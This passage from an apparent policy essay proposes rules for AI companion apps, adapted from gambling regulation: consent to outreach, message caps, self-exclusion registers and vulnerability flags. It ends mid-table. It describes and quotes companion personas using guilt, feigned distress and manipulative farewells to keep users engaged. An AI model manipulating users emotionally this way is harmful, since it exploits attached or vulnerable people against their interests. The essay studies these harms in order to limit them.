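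The High Court ruled in RTM's favour in January 2025. The judge accepted that the 2018 screens were fairly good and that he had wanted, perhaps craved, the marketing. But she found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose, so his consent was not freely given. On this reasoning, a company could do everything right and still break the law, because some customers would have an addiction it could not see.

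The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* on 21 April 2026, holding that the test for consent is objective. The customer must do something that signals agreement, and a court then decides whether that signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The court considers what the two sides communicated and the general structure of their relationship, not the customer's state of mind or individual vulnerability. The betting company and the data protection regulator had both accepted that an addiction might matter if the company knew or ought to have known about it. The judges rejected this too, because a company would then have to prove that a customer's judgment was sound, or that the company had no reason to doubt it.

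They did suggest two other arguments. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on his choices, the next consent box he ticks might not count as unambiguous consent. Using his data might also be unfair, whatever he had ticked, if the company knew or should have known that he could not choose freely. RTM had not argued either point, so neither decided the case.

The law may change again. The UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal "in part" on 28 September 2026, according to its case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The page lists three issues, including whether consent has a subjective element, but does not specify which of them the justices will hear.

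Under the Court of Appeal's test, a user's attachment to a companion would not by itself invalidate consent. A man who would agree to almost anything to hear from his companion would still give valid consent if the operator asked him clearly and he was free to refuse. The High Court's approach might have protected him, but the operator could not reliably have known which users it applied to.

An objective test does cover how the operator asks for consent. Suppose the companion writes, "Can I message you when you're away? I get so lonely." A judge can read the pressure in that message, and the official guidance that the Court of Appeal relied on excludes consent given under pressure. No court has yet applied this to a companion. A simpler safeguard is to adopt the Gambling Commission's rule for confirmation screens and have the operator ask in plain words, outside the chat.

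Consent also has to be specific. The Court of Appeal discusses an earlier case in which subscribers to a newsletter from the Brexit campaign Leave.EU had agreed to receive information that might interest them. A tribunal held that this did not cover advertisements for insurance. A phone's general permission for notifications is just as vague, so someone who taps "Allow" to see replies has not agreed to unprompted messages saying that her companion misses her.

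Consent law can stop an operator from asking for consent unfairly, but it does little to protect a user who is attached to a companion and agreed after being asked fairly. The Court of Appeal considered that the legislature should fill this kind of gap. A contact policy for companions therefore needs limits that apply even after the user has agreed.

### A contact policy for companions

The policy below draws on the gambling rules and the evidence on companions. A persona-voiced message is written in the voice of the companion character, as opposed to a plain notice from the operator.

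| Limit | What the operator must do | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Send no unsolicited outreach until the user switches it on | Code |
| Consent | Offer separate switches for suggestions, sales offers and persona-voiced messages, and for each channel. Ask on a settings screen, never through the companion. Ask again every six months, and stop if there is no answer | Code |
| Cap | Send at most two persona-voiced messages in any seven days, counting all characters and channels together | Code |
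| Quiet hours | Send nothing between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. in the user's time zone | Code |
| Silence | After one message, send no more until the user has written again | Code |
| Content | Use no guilt, no feigned distress and no hints at news that the user must come back to hear | A second model that checks each draft, and people who read a sample |
| Refusal | Put a button on every message that stops all persona-voiced messages with one tap | Code, through the suppression list |

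Service notices, such as those announcing a price change, need no consent and do not count towards the cap, as long as they contain nothing in the companion's voice. The program runs every check just before sending, whatever triggered the message.

The cap and the hours are judgment calls. No published study compares two messages a week with five, but an operator could find better numbers with a holdout test. Suzune, the Telegram bot described earlier, can send absent users up to four messages a day, or 28 a week.

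The policy needs a cap as well as the silence rule, because the silence rule protects the most attached users least. If each message has a chance r of getting a reply, independently of the others, the average number of messages sent, up to and including the first unanswered one, is 1 ÷ (1 − r). Suzune's operator reports that about 40% of its messages to people who have been away for hours get a reply, which would give an average of 1.7 messages. For a devoted user who answers 95% of the time, the average is 20, and only the cap prevents them from all arriving within days.

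Users who would like to hear from their companion every morning can still schedule a daily greeting, which the policy does not limit. The operator should accept such requests only on the settings screen. Otherwise the companion could end a chat with "Shall I write to you tomorrow?", and a polite "OK" would count as a request for that message.

The content rule is the weakest because it depends on a model's judgment. An operator that wants certainty can limit outreach to a fixed list of approved messages, as Duolingo does with its reminders, and let the model select one or send nothing. The messages would be less personal, but an auditor could quickly read all of them.

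When a user taps the refusal button, the program should add her to the suppression list and, unlike Miru's program, keep the refusal out of the relationship records. It should treat a refusal typed in the chat the same way, although it will need a model to recognise typed refusals and will miss some. Stronger protections, such as a binding request for no service at all or a stop that the operator applies when it sees signs of harm, must override the user's marketing settings.

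### One user's week

Suppose Ruth has switched on messages in the voice of her companion, Theo, and allowed them only as app notifications. She had not heard from him for a month before this week. His system drafts six messages.

| Time and channel | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 6 p.m., notification | "How did the interview go?" | Passes. Ruth replies |
| Tuesday, 11.40 p.m., notification | "Can't sleep. Are you up?" | Fails on quiet hours |
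| Wednesday, 1 p.m., email | "Your plan renews on Saturday at £9.99. P.S. from Theo: I'd hate to lose you." | Fails as drafted. Passes as a service notice without the postscript |
| Thursday, 5 p.m., notification | "There's something I've been meaning to tell you." | Fails on content |
| Friday, 5 p.m., notification | "Have a good time at your sister's tomorrow." | Passes. Ruth does not reply |
| Sunday, noon, notification | "You never told me how it went. Did I do something wrong?" | Fails on silence, the cap and content |

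Ruth gets two messages from Theo, plus one notice about her subscription if the operator removes the postscript. Code blocks the Tuesday message. Two coded checks each block the Sunday message, so it would be stopped even if the content check missed its appeal to guilt.

Only the content check can stop Thursday's message, the dangerous one. It arrives at a reasonable hour, on a channel Ruth chose, after she has answered the last message, and it would be only the second that week. It also uses the type of hook that worked best on departing users in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, while annoying them no more than a neutral farewell did. If the check misses it, Ruth probably won't complain, and the cap would then block Friday's harmless message because the program counts messages regardless of quality.

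### Where the gambling model fits badly

A regulator can restrict a bookmaker's offers without changing the product, because a customer who refuses all marketing can still place every bet he wants. A companion's message, however, is partly an advertisement and partly the product itself. Kindroid, for example, advertises messages, voice notes and calls from its companions as a feature. For a user who pays for that feature, a strict cap removes something she bought.

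This difference could also weaken the consent rule. European data protection law, which Britain inherited, presumes that consent is not free if a company requires it for a service that could be provided without it. The High Court judge in RTM's case observed that marketing was not a necessary part of online gambling. A companion operator might reply that outreach is necessary to its service because a companion that never writes first is not a friend. This argument is weak as long as comparable products work without outreach. Nomi makes its companions' messages about their own activities optional, and molroo's engine leaves outreach off unless a developer turns it on. Still, a legislator could settle the matter by requiring that conversation remain fully available, at the same price, to users who refuse outreach.

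Gambling inducements are easier to regulate than affectionate messages because their value can be measured in money. The Gambling Commission could therefore limit wagering requirements to ten times the bonus. Affection has no such measure, so a rule can limit how many affectionate messages an operator sends but not how much affection each contains.

The contact policy covers only outreach, so it does not apply once Ruth opens the app. Her companion, Theo, can then tell her that he hates it when she leaves, or ask her to promise to come back tomorrow. An operator that could no longer send notifications might well have its companions press users harder when they say goodbye. The content rule should therefore also cover what a companion writes when a user tries to leave.

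A bettor usually loses very little by missing an offer, but an isolated person who misses a kind message may miss the only one they would get that day. Bingo halls had a similar fear for their elderly customers. Opt-in outreach remains available to people who want it, but those who feel too low to reach out may also feel too low to find the settings. An operator can reduce that problem by showing everyone the choice once at registration, as British gambling sites must, with every option turned off.

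### Purpose, wording or frequency

A legislator who wants a shorter rule must choose whether to ban messages meant to bring users back, ban certain kinds of wording, or limit the number and timing of messages. Some American states have begun to legislate against prompts to return.

A ban based on a message's purpose matches the harm most closely, and operators can't evade it by rewording the message. But purpose is hard to prove, because almost any message can have a second, respectable purpose, as Project Omni's did. After such a ban, an operator's lawyers would make sure that only the respectable one was written down. The ban is much stronger if the regulator can see what the operator optimises for.

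Rules on wording are easier to apply to a single message but also easy to get around. Where British bookmakers may no longer offer free spins, they can offer a bonus for use on any product. A language model has far more alternatives. If a rule bans "I miss you", the model can write "The flat's quiet today", and a system that learns from which messages bring users back will find such substitutes without anyone looking for them. A wider ban on manipulative wording would cover the substitute, but people would disagree about which messages it covered, and the classifications from the operator's checking model would differ too. Wording rules work best against flagrant cases, such as a companion that threatens to harm itself if the user leaves.

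A frequency limit can be checked without interpretation, because auditors can count the messages in the send log and users can count the ones on their phones. Operators would try to evade it by changing what counts as a message. They might divide messages among several characters, move them to email, add a line from the companion to a billing notice, or replace them with a red badge on the app's icon. A careful definition can block each of these. But a frequency limit does not restrict what messages say, so an operator allowed two messages a week could make both manipulative and still comply.

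Limits that code can enforce are a better basis for binding law than rules on wording and purpose. These limits include the default setting, the cap on messages, quiet hours and the requirement to stop when a user doesn't reply. A regulator can check them from records of times and channels, without reading anyone's private messages. Enforcing rules on wording and purpose requires access to message texts and training records, and people who can judge them. That effort is worthwhile mainly for operators large enough to run an algorithm that learns which two messages a week work best.

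## Building self-exclusion for companion products

Under the contact policy above, Ruth can stop Theo's messages with one tap, but on a lonely evening she can switch them back on just as easily. Self-exclusion would hold her to her decision to stop them. A gambler who excludes himself from one operator can still open an account with another, a weakness that *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* describes. Britain, Australia and Sweden therefore have national registers that cover many operators.

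### How a national register works

A not-for-profit company runs Britain's register for online gambling, Gamstop, which is free to use. The privacy policy that Gamstop updated in July 2026 sets out most of the process:

1. The person confirms an email address, then gives their name, date of birth, current and former postcodes, and the email addresses and mobile numbers they use or have used. They prove their identity by answering questions from a credit agency or by matching a photo of themselves to an official document.
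2. They choose a minimum period of six months, one year or five years, which they cannot cut short.
3. Every licensed operator must check its customers against the register once a day, and again whenever someone logs in or tries to open an account. The customers' details arrive hashed, which means that a formula has turned each one into a string of characters that Gamstop can compare without seeing the original. If there is no match, Gamstop deletes the data.
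4. If there is a match, the operator must refuse the customer and stop marketing to them. The customer has to ask each operator for any money left in the account.
5. When the minimum period ends, the exclusion stays in place for up to seven more years unless the person asks to leave. Gamstop then waits at least 24 hours before removing it. For the next seven years it tells operators that the person was once excluded, and they may still turn the person away.

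Australia's BetStop, which covers online and phone betting, differs mainly in how people leave. *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) describes exclusions that last from three months to a lifetime and end on the chosen date. Someone who wants to leave early must normally complete three months, talk to a doctor, psychologist or counsellor, sign a statutory declaration and wait another seven days. Registrants can also name up to five support persons, and BetStop tells these people if the registrant tries to cancel or when the exclusion is about to end.

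An automatic end date can draw people back. In interviews for *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025), which Australia's media regulator, ACMA, commissioned, one former registrant had not been thinking about gambling until BetStop, the register, emailed a reminder that the exclusion was about to expire. When it expired, the registrant said, "that day I jumped straight back on".

In July 2026, 614,738 people were registered with Gamstop, more than half of them on five-year exclusions (Gamstop, 2026). People who choose five years can have their exclusion renew automatically, and can turn this off only in the last six months of each period. *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK* (Focus Gaming News) reports that more than half had chosen automatic renewal by the end of 2025. Many people therefore want an exclusion that is very hard to undo.

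BetStop is smaller, with 65,430 registrations between August 2023 and June 2026, according to ACMA's *BetStop* statistics. Of those registrations, 38% were for life, and 40,160 people are still excluded. *Understanding public awareness of BetStop in Australia*, from the government research institute AIFS, puts the number of high-risk bettors at about 400,000, so BetStop covers at most about a tenth of them. Only a third of Australian bettors had heard of BetStop.

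### How many people gamble anyway

When the research firm Ipsos evaluated Gamstop in 2024, three-quarters of respondents had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling altogether, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025). In the Australian survey, 81% of people who used to bet online on sports or races had stopped, and another 15% had cut down.

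Only about 3% of the people invited to either survey replied. Gamstop Group reports that Ipsos invited 175,000 Gamstop users and got 4,651 replies, and the Australian researchers got 381 replies from 12,876 invitations. People who are doing well are probably more willing to answer, and the Australian figures provide some evidence of this. Of those who replied, 24% had at some point named a support person, but Eccles reports that only about one in ten active registrants has one. Neither survey had a comparison group, and people often sign up after a bad loss, when some would have cut down anyway.

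A Swedish survey has the opposite bias. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) surveyed members of a market research panel. Of the 133 who had used the national register, Spelpaus, and said whether they had gambled during their exclusion, 65 (49%) had. But the survey accepted only people who had gambled in the past year, so it left out anyone who had excluded themselves earlier and stopped for good. Some respondents had also bought lottery tickets or played in restaurant casinos, which Spelpaus does not fully cover. The true failure rate probably lies in the wide range between the Swedish figure and those from the registers' own users.

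People who keep gambling after self-excluding tend to do so where the register does not apply. In an earlier survey of 1,703 Gamstop users, 471 still gambled, 300 of them in person and 200 on sites without a British licence, according to Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion*. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) reports that some of these sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos", using the register's name to reach the people it protects. In Australia, AAP's *Self-excluded gamblers turn to illegal offshore sites* gives figures showing that half of those who used offshore sites were on BetStop. The licensed betting industry commissioned those figures and wants the government to act against its offshore competitors.

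Other people get past the identity check. The Gambling Commission warns that people on Gamstop may still be able to gamble after minor changes to their details. Eccles cites an Australian who lost more than A$70,000 after opening an account with a different first name, email address and phone number.

A register can still help people who could get around it. One man told the Australian researchers that he still bet at the pub with friends every couple of weeks, but that online gambling had been "almost too easy". Most interviewees who had taken up or increased other kinds of gambling said they were better off overall. The protection seems weakest for people who are most unwell. Among patients at a Swedish clinic, those who gambled despite an exclusion had psychiatric conditions more often than those who did not, according to *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity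 in Patients with Gambling Disorder*.

### The Sky Betting penalty

An operator can also know who has excluded themselves and still write to them. On 2 November 2021 the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming, which RTM later took to court, emailed an offer of free spins at its online casino, Sky Vegas, to 41,395 people who had excluded themselves and 249,159 who had unsubscribed from marketing. The Gambling Commission fined it £1.17 million in March 2022, or about £4 for each of these people.

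Different software usually handles logins and email, so a product can block an excluded user's login and still email them if a single campaign skips the suppression list. In Australia, six betting providers broke BetStop's rules, some by sending marketing to people on the register, according to The Daily Aus' *Online gambling sites found to have breached BetStop rules*. Eccles heard from registrants who received notifications because they had never deleted the app, and of people distressed by a message about new terms of use. He also describes a provider that legally emailed promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their exclusions ended.

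Eccles recommends that providers send excluded people only the messages the register's own rules require, and resume marketing after an exclusion only if the person asks for it unprompted. Both rules suit companion products, whose operators could otherwise describe almost any message as service information.

### What companion users can do now

Companion users have much weaker tools. In 2024 Character.AI announced a notice that appears after an hour of use, and in August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. Users can dismiss these with a tap and override the time limits built into their phones almost as easily. The other option is to delete the account, which usually destroys the companion and the chat history.

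So someone who wants three months away from a companion has to either rely on a reminder that she can ignore or accept a permanent loss. No major companion app appears to offer a lockout that the user cannot cancel, and no operator or regulator appears to have proposed a shared register. The design below therefore adapts the gambling schemes and has not been tried.

### Three levels of exclusion

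| | Pause outreach | Close one app | Register across apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | All unsolicited outreach | Outreach and all use of the app | Outreach and use of every app covered |
| Identity data | The account and its contact addresses | Also hashed phone number, payment card and device | Confirmed email addresses and phone numbers, held by an independent body |
| Chat history | Stays in use | Sealed, unless the user chooses deletion | Sealed by each app. The register never receives it |
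| What the persona may say | Nothing about the pause unless the user mentions it | One fixed farewell, if the user wants it | Nothing, because enrolment takes place on the register's website |
| Return | Outreach stays off until the user turns it on | On request, after 24 hours | On request to the register, then to each app |

Some people want only the first level. In the Australian survey, 13% of respondents had not bet online in the year before they joined BetStop, and they were more likely than regular gamblers to have joined to stop the marketing. A companion user might likewise enjoy the conversations but want to start them herself. She would choose a period, perhaps between a month and a year, during which she could not switch outreach back on. The pause would also cover sales offers, suggestions and the red badge on the app's icon. Her pill reminders would continue because she asked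 for them.

The operator has to stop the heartbeat as well as the messages. Otherwise the companion may spend the pause writing diary entries about the user's silence and bring them up the next time she opens the app. The operator should record the pause in the suppression list, like any other refusal. If she mentions the pause, the persona can acknowledge it but may not ask her to end it.

Users who want the app closed to them should be able to enrol on a settings page that also works in a web browser, so that they don't have to open a chat. The persona should have no chance to argue, because companions often answered a simple goodbye with manipulation in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. If a user types "I need to stop using this", the program should show a link to the settings page before the persona answers.

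Many users will still want to say goodbye. The operator could let them write a last message and answer it with a fixed text such as "Goodbye, Ruth. Take care of yourself." A reply written by the model would mean more to the user, but for the same reason it might persuade them to stay. The exclusion should take effect before the farewell appears, so that the farewell can't change the user's decision.

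Sealing the chat history means the operator keeps it but cannot put it into prompts, train on it or use it to choose advertisements. Deletion should be a separate choice that takes effect after a delay, perhaps two weeks, because people often enrol when they feel at their worst. Under BetStop, betting companies must close an excluded customer's account, and Eccles found that this can mean losing the betting records that would show whether a returning customer was at risk. A companion user could lose years of conversation, and many people would not enrol if that happened immediately.

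The operator also has to stop billing and recognise an excluded user who opens a new account. Matching the phone number, payment card and device would catch most people who return on impulse. A determined person with a new phone would get through, as some self-excluded gamblers do.

Exclusion periods should probably be shorter than in gambling, with options of a week, a month, three months and a year. Being unable to bet leaves nobody worse off, but a companion may be the only one a user talks to at night. The closed app should therefore show a crisis line and ways to reach other people. Users also need a way to end the exclusion early, and a seven-day wait like BetStop's would outlast most impulses. In the Australian survey, 14% had tried to cancel early but only 2% had done so, and the interviewees who had tried and given up were glad to still be on the register.

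When the minimum period ends, the app should stay closed until the user asks to return, as under Gamstop, and the operator should not send a countdown or reminder unless she requested one. When she returns, outreach should be off by default. The prompt for the first new conversation should not mention how long she was away, because with a design like Miru's, the companion could greet her with a reproach.

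### What a shared register would have to know

A register shared across apps would help someone who leaves one companion and downloads another the same evening. However, a companion app may know only a user's email address, whereas betting companies must verify their customers' identities under money-laundering law. To match people as reliably as Gamstop does, every app would have to collect the legal name and date of birth of all its users, including the great majority who never exclude themselves.

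A register that matches only confirmed email addresses and phone numbers would be easier to evade but would not require this. Self-exclusion mainly protects people who are trying to stick to their own decision, so the weaker match seems the better choice.

Even this register would hold sensitive data. Being on it would suggest that someone had a relationship with an AI, perhaps a sexual one, and that it went badly. The daily checks would reveal more, because each app would send in its whole customer list, and the register's operator could work out who uses companions at all. Hashing alone would not solve this, because a British mobile number is 07 followed by nine digits, and an ordinary gaming computer can hash all billion possibilities in seconds and look for matches. The register would need a matching method that uses a secret key and hides each customer's details from the operator.

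The betting industry has suggested that BetStop send its list to every provider so that they don't have to keep checking it. Eccles rejected this because nobody could protect the data once nearly 200 companies of very different sizes held it. That argument is even stronger for companion apps, since some are hobby projects with a few hundred users. A register should return only "excluded" or "not excluded", and should not copy Gamstop's practice of telling operators for seven years about exclusions that have ended. Each app a person used can keep its own record that outreach must not resume until she asks for it.

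The refusal screen can also reveal that someone has self-excluded. A suspicious husband could try to open a companion account with his wife's email address to see whether the app refuses it. The app should confirm that the person controls the address before it shows any result. The same step would stop him from enrolling her without her knowledge.

A binding register across apps would probably also need its own statute, though an operator could offer the first two levels now. Gamstop processes registrants' data on the basis of its contract with them rather than their consent, because people could undo their exclusion by withdrawing consent. But British and European law requires a further justification for processing data about health or sex life, and a contract does not qualify. If a court decided that membership of a companion register revealed such information, the register would need either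 explicit consent, which people could withdraw, or a specific law authorising it.

### Grief at losing a companion

Leaving a companion can feel like a bereavement. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role play from its app, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and value the new version less. In further experiments, users said they felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products.

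For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks surveyed users of another companion app, Soulmate, around the time it shut down in 2023. Their reactions ranged from indifference to the kind of grief people feel when someone dies, and some tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The sample was small and included only people willing to write about the loss, so it can't show how common severe grief is.

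In both cases a company imposed the change. Someone who chooses to leave, and knows that she can return, may grieve less, although she may also feel guilt that Soulmate's users had no reason to feel. No study appears to have followed people who voluntarily locked themselves out of a companion. An operator that introduced the second level should survey those who enrol, including about whether they miss the companion and whom they talk to instead, and compare them with similar users who did not enrol.

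The Replika study also has a practical consequence for users who return. If the operator replaces the underlying model while a user is away, her sealed history will not preserve the companion she knew. After a year, she may find the same name and memories but a different manner, and feel the loss then. The operator should warn her of this when she enrols, and tell her when she returns if the model has changed.

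Soulmate's users also show how a chat history can defeat an exclusion. A user who downloads her conversations can paste them into another product and have something like her companion back within minutes. The operator can't refuse her a copy, because data protection law in Britain and Europe gives her a right to one, but the operator doesn't have to put a download button on the enrolment screen.

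### Assistants and open models

Someone who has come to treat ChatGPT or Muse as a companion may also need it for work. Few such people would close their whole account, because they would lose access for work too. The operator could instead turn off only the companion features for a period. This would disable named personas, romantic role play, relationship messages and memories of personal conversations, but keep search, coding and errands available.

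Code can enforce most of that list, but it can't stop a lonely user from telling a plain assistant about her day or the assistant from answering warmly. A second model could detect conversations that have turned into companionship and steer them back to the task. It would miss some of them and interrupt others it should have left alone, and a cold answer to someone in distress would be a serious mistake. For assistants, self-exclusion may have to mean reducing companionship rather than eliminating it.

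A register cannot cover open models. A person can download one, add a heartbeat component and run a companion at home, as some of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed had done in some form. There may then be no operator to check the register. Unlicensed gambling sites leave a similar gap, but a regulator can treat them as illegal, whereas running a model on one's own computer is lawful. Small apps might also advertise that they ignore the register, as "non-Gamstop" casinos do.

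Blocking software on the user's device covers part of this gap. Britain's TalkBanStop scheme, assessed in GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026), combines Gamstop with counselling and Gamban, a program that blocks gambling sites and apps. A similar program could block companion apps and the websites that distribute companion models. It could not easily detect a model already on the computer, but it would make it somewhat harder to start a conversation on impulse.

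### Whether an exclusion survives a sale

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will continue and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

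A buyer that wants to revive a platform will consider writing to everyone who has left, including people who excluded themselves. Those people would be protected only if the seller had transferred their exclusions along with their addresses and the buyer had loaded them before sending anything. An exclusion from a single app is an entry in the seller's database, which the buyer could lose when moving the accounts to a new system. An independent register would be more reliable because the buyer would have to check it like any other operator.

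For exclusions from one app, the law or the operator's terms could require anyone who acquires an excluded person's account data to take on the exclusion too, with the same scope and end date. A stricter rule would keep excluded accounts out of the sale. Character.AI's treatment of under-18s suggests that this is feasible, but an adult who meant to return could lose the companion for good. Users will differ on which rule they prefer, so the operator should ask them when they enrol in self-exclusion. Asking at the time of the sale would mean contacting people who had asked not to be contacted.

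## Using signs of vulnerability to stop outreach

Self-exclusion protects only people who ask for it, and many people in trouble never ask for help. *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling* (Samsel, Noaeen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 71% of people with a gambling problem have never sought treatment. Britain therefore also requires online gambling operators to look for signs of harm and to stop marketing to customers who show strong signs. A companion operator could similarly use a vulnerability flag that switches off unsolicited outreach to a user's account.

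### What British gambling operators must do

The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* makes this duty a condition of the operator's licence. "Customer interaction" here covers three tasks: identifying customers who may be suffering harm, acting to reduce it, and checking whether the action worked. From the moment a customer opens an account, the operator must monitor at least seven things:

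- how much the customer spends
- patterns in that spending, such as large deposits on payday
- time spent gambling, including time at night
- gambling behaviour, such as chasing losses
- what the customer tells staff, including angry complaints and requests for a bonus after a loss
- use of tools for controlling gambling, such as repeated time-outs
- account details, such as failed deposits

The examples come from the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), which operators must take into account. The guidance ranks responses by strength. The mildest include a pop-up suggesting a deposit limit, and stronger ones are phoning the customer, imposing a spending limit, stopping direct marketing and new bonuses, and finally ending the business relationship. An operator that sees serious signs must go straight to a strong response.

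Since 12 February 2023, operators have had to stop marketing to any customer who shows strong indicators of harm and prevent that customer from taking up new bonuses. Software must act on strong indicators automatically. A person must then review each case, and the customer can contest the decision. The guidance describes a case in which an operator kept offering bonuses to a customer who had mentioned a recent bereavement and said he was struggling with his gambling.

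The rule's weak point is that each operator defines "strong" for itself. The Gambling Commission's *Consultation response* reports that respondents broadly supported the marketing stop, but some wanted more detail on what counts as a strong indicator, while others wanted less guidance and more flexibility. The Commission notes that operators have often set their thresholds for deposits or losses far too high, given what most people can afford to spend on leisure. It therefore also requires operators to check that they interact with at least as many customers as the published rate of problem gambling would imply. If that rate were 3% for some game, an operator with 100,000 players would need to interact with about 3,000. A regulator of AI companions could not yet set a minimum of this kind, because nobody has published a rate of harmful dependence on them.

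### How well detection works in gambling

Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff (2025), in *AI and player risk identification and response*, reviewed 68 studies that used 65 behavioural indicators in total. They scored each indicator by how often it appeared and how good the studies were. Payment indicators, such as the number and size of deposits, ranked highest, taking five of the top ten places.

That finding is hard to apply to companions, because a flat monthly subscription produces few such signs. The signs a companion operator does have resemble two others in the review, what customers tell the company and how they use tools for limiting themselves. Official guidance often recommends both, but the review found few studies that support them. This may only be because researchers rarely get access to those records.

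It is hard to give a typical error rate for detection. Of the 68 studies, 43 tried to predict which players were at risk, and many of these used large datasets and sophisticated methods but did not publish adequate measures of performance. The reviewers also had to leave out many commercial detection tools because the companies disclose too little about how they work.

Any accuracy figure also depends on the outcome the model predicts. Researchers often use a questionnaire about gambling problems or later self-exclusion, because operators already have a record of the latter. A model that predicted self-exclusion perfectly would find people who were going to seek help anyway. It might do much worse at finding people who never would, who most need the operator to notice them.

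There is even less evidence on what happens after a customer is flagged. The Commission's guidance cites a 2015 study of pop-up messages on an online slot machine, in which personalised feedback worked better, and advises operators to test their own messages. That study doesn't show whether flagged customers are better off when the marketing stops. The closest evidence is the Australian trial by Rockloff and colleagues, in which bettors who opted out of marketing reported less betting and less harm. But those bettors were volunteers and hadn't been flagged by a detection system.

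### Candidate signs for companions

The ratings below are judgements about whether a sign indicates harm to a companion user, and not about how easily software can detect it.

| Sign | What a program could look for | Harmless explanations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night use | Chats between midnight and five on several nights a week | Shift work, a new baby | Weak |
| Rising hours | Time in the app far above the user's own average | A holiday, a long role-play story | Moderate for heavy use, weak for a rise |
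| Failed attempts to quit | Cancelling and resubscribing, or asking to end a pause early | A new phone, an expired bank card | Moderate |
| Statements of isolation | "You're the only one I talk to" | Ordinary loneliness | Weak on its own |
| Crisis disclosures | Talk of suicide, self-harm or paranoid beliefs | Fiction, song lyrics, worry about a friend | Strong |

The argument for treating night use as a sign of vulnerability comes from gambling. According to the Gambling Commission, research indicates that the highest-risk customers are much more likely than others to gamble overnight. Lost sleep is also harmful in itself. But a companion doesn't necessarily cause a user's insomnia, and it may be the only company available at three in the morning.

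Heavy use has more direct support as a sign of vulnerability, because the heaviest users in OpenAI's month-long study with MIT had the worst outcomes on average. But that result compares different people, so it does not show that a rise in one person's hours predicts trouble. Very long sessions appear to be rare among teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, fewer than 2% of them talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours straight.

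Repeated failure to cut down is one of the criteria doctors use to diagnose gambling disorder. Nobody knows how well it predicts harm from AI companions, but unlike the other signs, it also shows what the user wants. Stopping outreach to someone who keeps trying to leave respects her decision even if she is well.

Loneliness is too common among users to be a useful flag. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most of the young people surveyed use chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance is narrower and covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It would include a user who says "I skipped my sister's wedding to stay in with you" but not one who says "I'm lonely tonight."

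An explicit disclosure of a crisis needs less interpretation than any other sign of vulnerability, but a safety system can still fail to act on it. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. OpenAI responded that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, so much of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Geo News adds that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The software may have detected the danger in the other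 accounts without reaching the threshold for an alert. Even so, a system that needs weeks of history will fail someone who is already in crisis when they start using it.

### How many users show signs of dependence or distress

The best published figures are for ChatGPT, a general assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show certain signs in a given week:

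| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improve, since small differences in measurement have a large effect on such low rates.

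Those figures date from October 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have published newer ones. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives only a new total of more than 900 million weekly users. If the rate of heightened attachment was still 0.15%, about 1.35 million people would show it each week.

A more recent study, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. These figures can't replace OpenAI's, because they count everyone who sought support, and seeking support is not a sign of dependence.

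Companion apps probably have a higher rate of emotional reliance than ChatGPT, because people come to them for a relationship. No companion operator appears to have published its rate. The calculation below therefore uses OpenAI's published rate of 0.15% and, for comparison, an invented rate of 5%.

### What a flag gets wrong among a million users

Suppose a companion app has a million users and a detector more accurate than any yet demonstrated for this purpose. It flags 90% of the users who are at risk (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

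At a prevalence of 0.15%, 1,500 users are at risk. The detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also flags 5% of the other 998,500 users, or 49,925 people.

| | 0.15% at risk | 5% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 45,000 |
| Missed | 150 | 5,000 |
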